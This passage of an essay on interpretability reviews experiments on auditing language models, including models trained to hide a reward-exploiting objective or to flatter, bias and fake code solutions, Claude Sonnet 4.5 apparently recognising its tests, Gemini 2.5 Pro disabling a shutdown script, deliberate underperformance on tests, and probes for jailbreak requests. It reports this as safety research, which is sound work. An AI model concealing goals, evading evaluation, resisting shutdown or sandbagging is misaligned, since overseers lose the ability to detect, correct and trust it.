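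Most pairs among 64 of the chip's transistors were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors act independently. But a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would be active together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in brains and often hope it will reveal how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. Despite its name, it involves no intervention. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, another of the chip's stores. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

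Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip depends on both signals, but finding them this way doesn't explain how it carries out an instruction, just as reading the board from Othello-GPT doesn't explain how the network computes it.

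### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains than on a processor. They accept that the two are very different. Neurons are analogue, typically have far more inputs than transistors, and do much more in parallel. The brain also evolved, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can reach every part of it.

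A stronger objection is that Jonas and Kording applied standard analyses without a hypothesis about the chip, and only to the first moments of three games. The researchers who explained the fruit fly's compass, by contrast, were testing a mechanism that theorists had already proposed. Jonas and Kording agree that testing the right structure would be reasonably easy once someone had thought of it. Their experiment is good evidence that these analyses don't produce an explanation by themselves, even from complete data, but much weaker evidence about whether the analyses can test one.

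### Hiding something in a language model

Researchers who study neural networks can create their own test cases. They can set the weights of a very small network by hand so that it follows a chosen algorithm, as Geiger and colleagues did for comparing shapes. Barez and colleagues suggest building shared benchmarks from toy models with known mechanisms and tasks with known circuits, because the field still has no widely accepted way to compare its methods. They also leave open whether a network's behavior has a single correct mechanistic explanation. Méloux and colleagues found with tiny networks that knowing what a network computes isn't enough to judge an explanation of how it does so.

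With large models, researchers usually train a behaviour into the model and ask someone else to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. Such an audit can therefore succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to rank the methods they used. The teams also can't repeat the exercise now that they know the answer.

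In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off fake solutions to impossible programming problems. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing a model that behaved that way. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for one of each pair and a stronger one for the other.

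The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The team ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
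| Many prompts that make the model write the *user's* messages | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words are fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only by questioning the model, and they depend on a second model to write a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

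Tools that read or change activations gave mixed results. Besides steering, these included sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles" (models trained to describe activations in words). On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference to the success rate on the equivalent models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

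### What the audits measure

The ranking depends heavily on how the models learned the behaviour. Giving models text to continue worked 86.6 per cent of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, perhaps because the task resembles their training. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of training best imitates a future model picking up a bad behaviour by accident. They also warn that their narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make the internal tools look better than they are.

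The scores also depend on the investigator. When given a sparse autoencoder for a model that faked programming solutions, the investigator saw features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. It never used the simple text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A more capable investigator might therefore learn more from the same evidence.

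Internal tools helped a lot in some cases. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one group of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two of the questioning tools.

All of these tests require investigators to find a behaviour, which they can do without learning anything about its mechanism. Questioning also works only if the behaviour, or some sign of it, eventually appears in the model's output. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which investigators without access to model internals couldn't identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

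### A plain probe beats a dictionary

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a simpler comparison of methods, in which they already knew what they were looking for. They had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether these helped with any task that people outside interpretability care about. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing them on detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B.

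The detectors were trained on 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. A request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak got the model to comply. Some harmless requests, such as one to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters, contained harmful text, so a detector couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming words.

A plain linear probe did better on the new requests than probes built on sparse autoencoder features. The team had expected the reverse, because a probe that uses the whole activation can pick up thousands of accidental patterns in its training data, while one restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to. On the ranking score that Xun used, where guessing gives 0.5, the plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and just over 0.999 on the new requests. No single autoencoder feature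 could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse on the new requests.

Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on its reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, the score fell by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new requests.

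Smith and colleagues can't say which of several explanations is right. The autoencoder may have missed or distorted some of the necessary concepts. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. Or the dictionary may contain features for accidental patterns as well as real ones, in which case restricting the number of features doesn't protect against the accidental ones.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the autoencoders, because the team had used them to improve the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before training the final detectors, which probably helped the plain probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also reveal such flaws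 in a dataset.

The probe's near-perfect score may be enough for a monitor, even though it doesn't show that Gemma uses the information. The result is evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors and casts some doubt on whether their features are the ones that matter. They may still help researchers discover things nobody had thought to label.

### Judging by usefulness

Smith and colleagues made sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this result and similar ones from other groups. At the end of 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the same Google DeepMind team said it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now judges its work by "proxy tasks", which have a measurable result on today's models that should indicate progress towards making future AI safe. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and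 reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't do better. The DeepMind team concludes that a very incomplete understanding was enough to repair the test, but acknowledges that side effects of such an edit are hard to rule out.

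In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment where it could disable a script that would shut it down, and sometimes it did. The team read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. An observer might instead have attributed the behaviour to a desire to survive. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The confusion explanation is interpretive, and the team tested it without examining activations, by changing the model's instructions and seeing whether it behaved as predicted.

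The team no longer thinks that methods for studying a model's internals are inherently more rigorous, but it still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody was looking for. In one study the team supervised, researchers came across features that were active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. Changing these features could make the model invent facts instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question.

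### The case against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, and Laura Hiscott had argued for a more drastic change in May 2025, in an AI Frontiers article called *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. In their view, a large model's behaviour, like the weather, depends on countless weak interactions, so researchers should start with patterns across many neurons. Meteorologists don't predict storms by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of each neuron.

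They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, while the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. If the explanation captured everything the model does, a much smaller model could presumably do the same job.

This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a *whole* model. It is weaker against explaining one behaviour, since a few hundred neurons account for most of Llama's choice between "is" and "are" in simple sentences. But the point about unusual cases still applies to single behaviours. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a months-long study of the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, in which researchers found components involved in one task that worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

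They also cite the field's record, describing its returns as "roughly nonexistent". Some of their examples aren't mechanistic in the causal sense, including saliency maps, which Olah wanted to distinguish from his own work. They prefer representation engineering, which finds directions for properties such as honesty and uses them to change a model's behaviour. The refusal experiments show the strength and weakness of this approach, since adding a direction controls refusal but doesn't explain how it normally comes about.

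### Knowing when a method will fail

A good score on a proxy task doesn't show under what conditions the method will stop working. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering direction can lose its effect, or a monitor can miss a dangerous activation, without any visible error. Research they cite found that directions computed on one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. DeepMind's team similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

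A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if every method has to beat simply questioning the model, researchers will keep the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand a model. The DeepMind team partly anticipates these objections. They allow predicting an intervention's effects as a proxy task, which is a reasonable test of understanding. They also leave room for curiosity, but want researchers to set a time limit and then look for a task that confirms what they have found.

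Barez and colleagues describe the alternative, "ambitious" interpretability, whose supporters think that only a full account of a model's algorithms could rule out hidden failures. Leo Gao, one of them, proposes starting with loose standards for explanations and tightening them as methods improve. The approach can't currently provide this assurance. If researchers have examined 30 per cent of a model's computation and found no circuit for deception, one may still exist in the other 70 per cent.

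Even careful work on small networks can be incomplete. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn certain operations on groups. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both had missed something.

Mechanistic explanations have sometimes helped to predict failures, such as CLIP's mistakes on objects with text labels attached and GPT-2's mistakes on sentences with repeated names. Researchers could compare the pragmatic and ambitious approaches by testing how well each predicts failures. One group would get a probe and its benchmark scores, and another would also get an explanation of how the model computes what the probe reads. Both groups would then predict which new requests the probe will get wrong.
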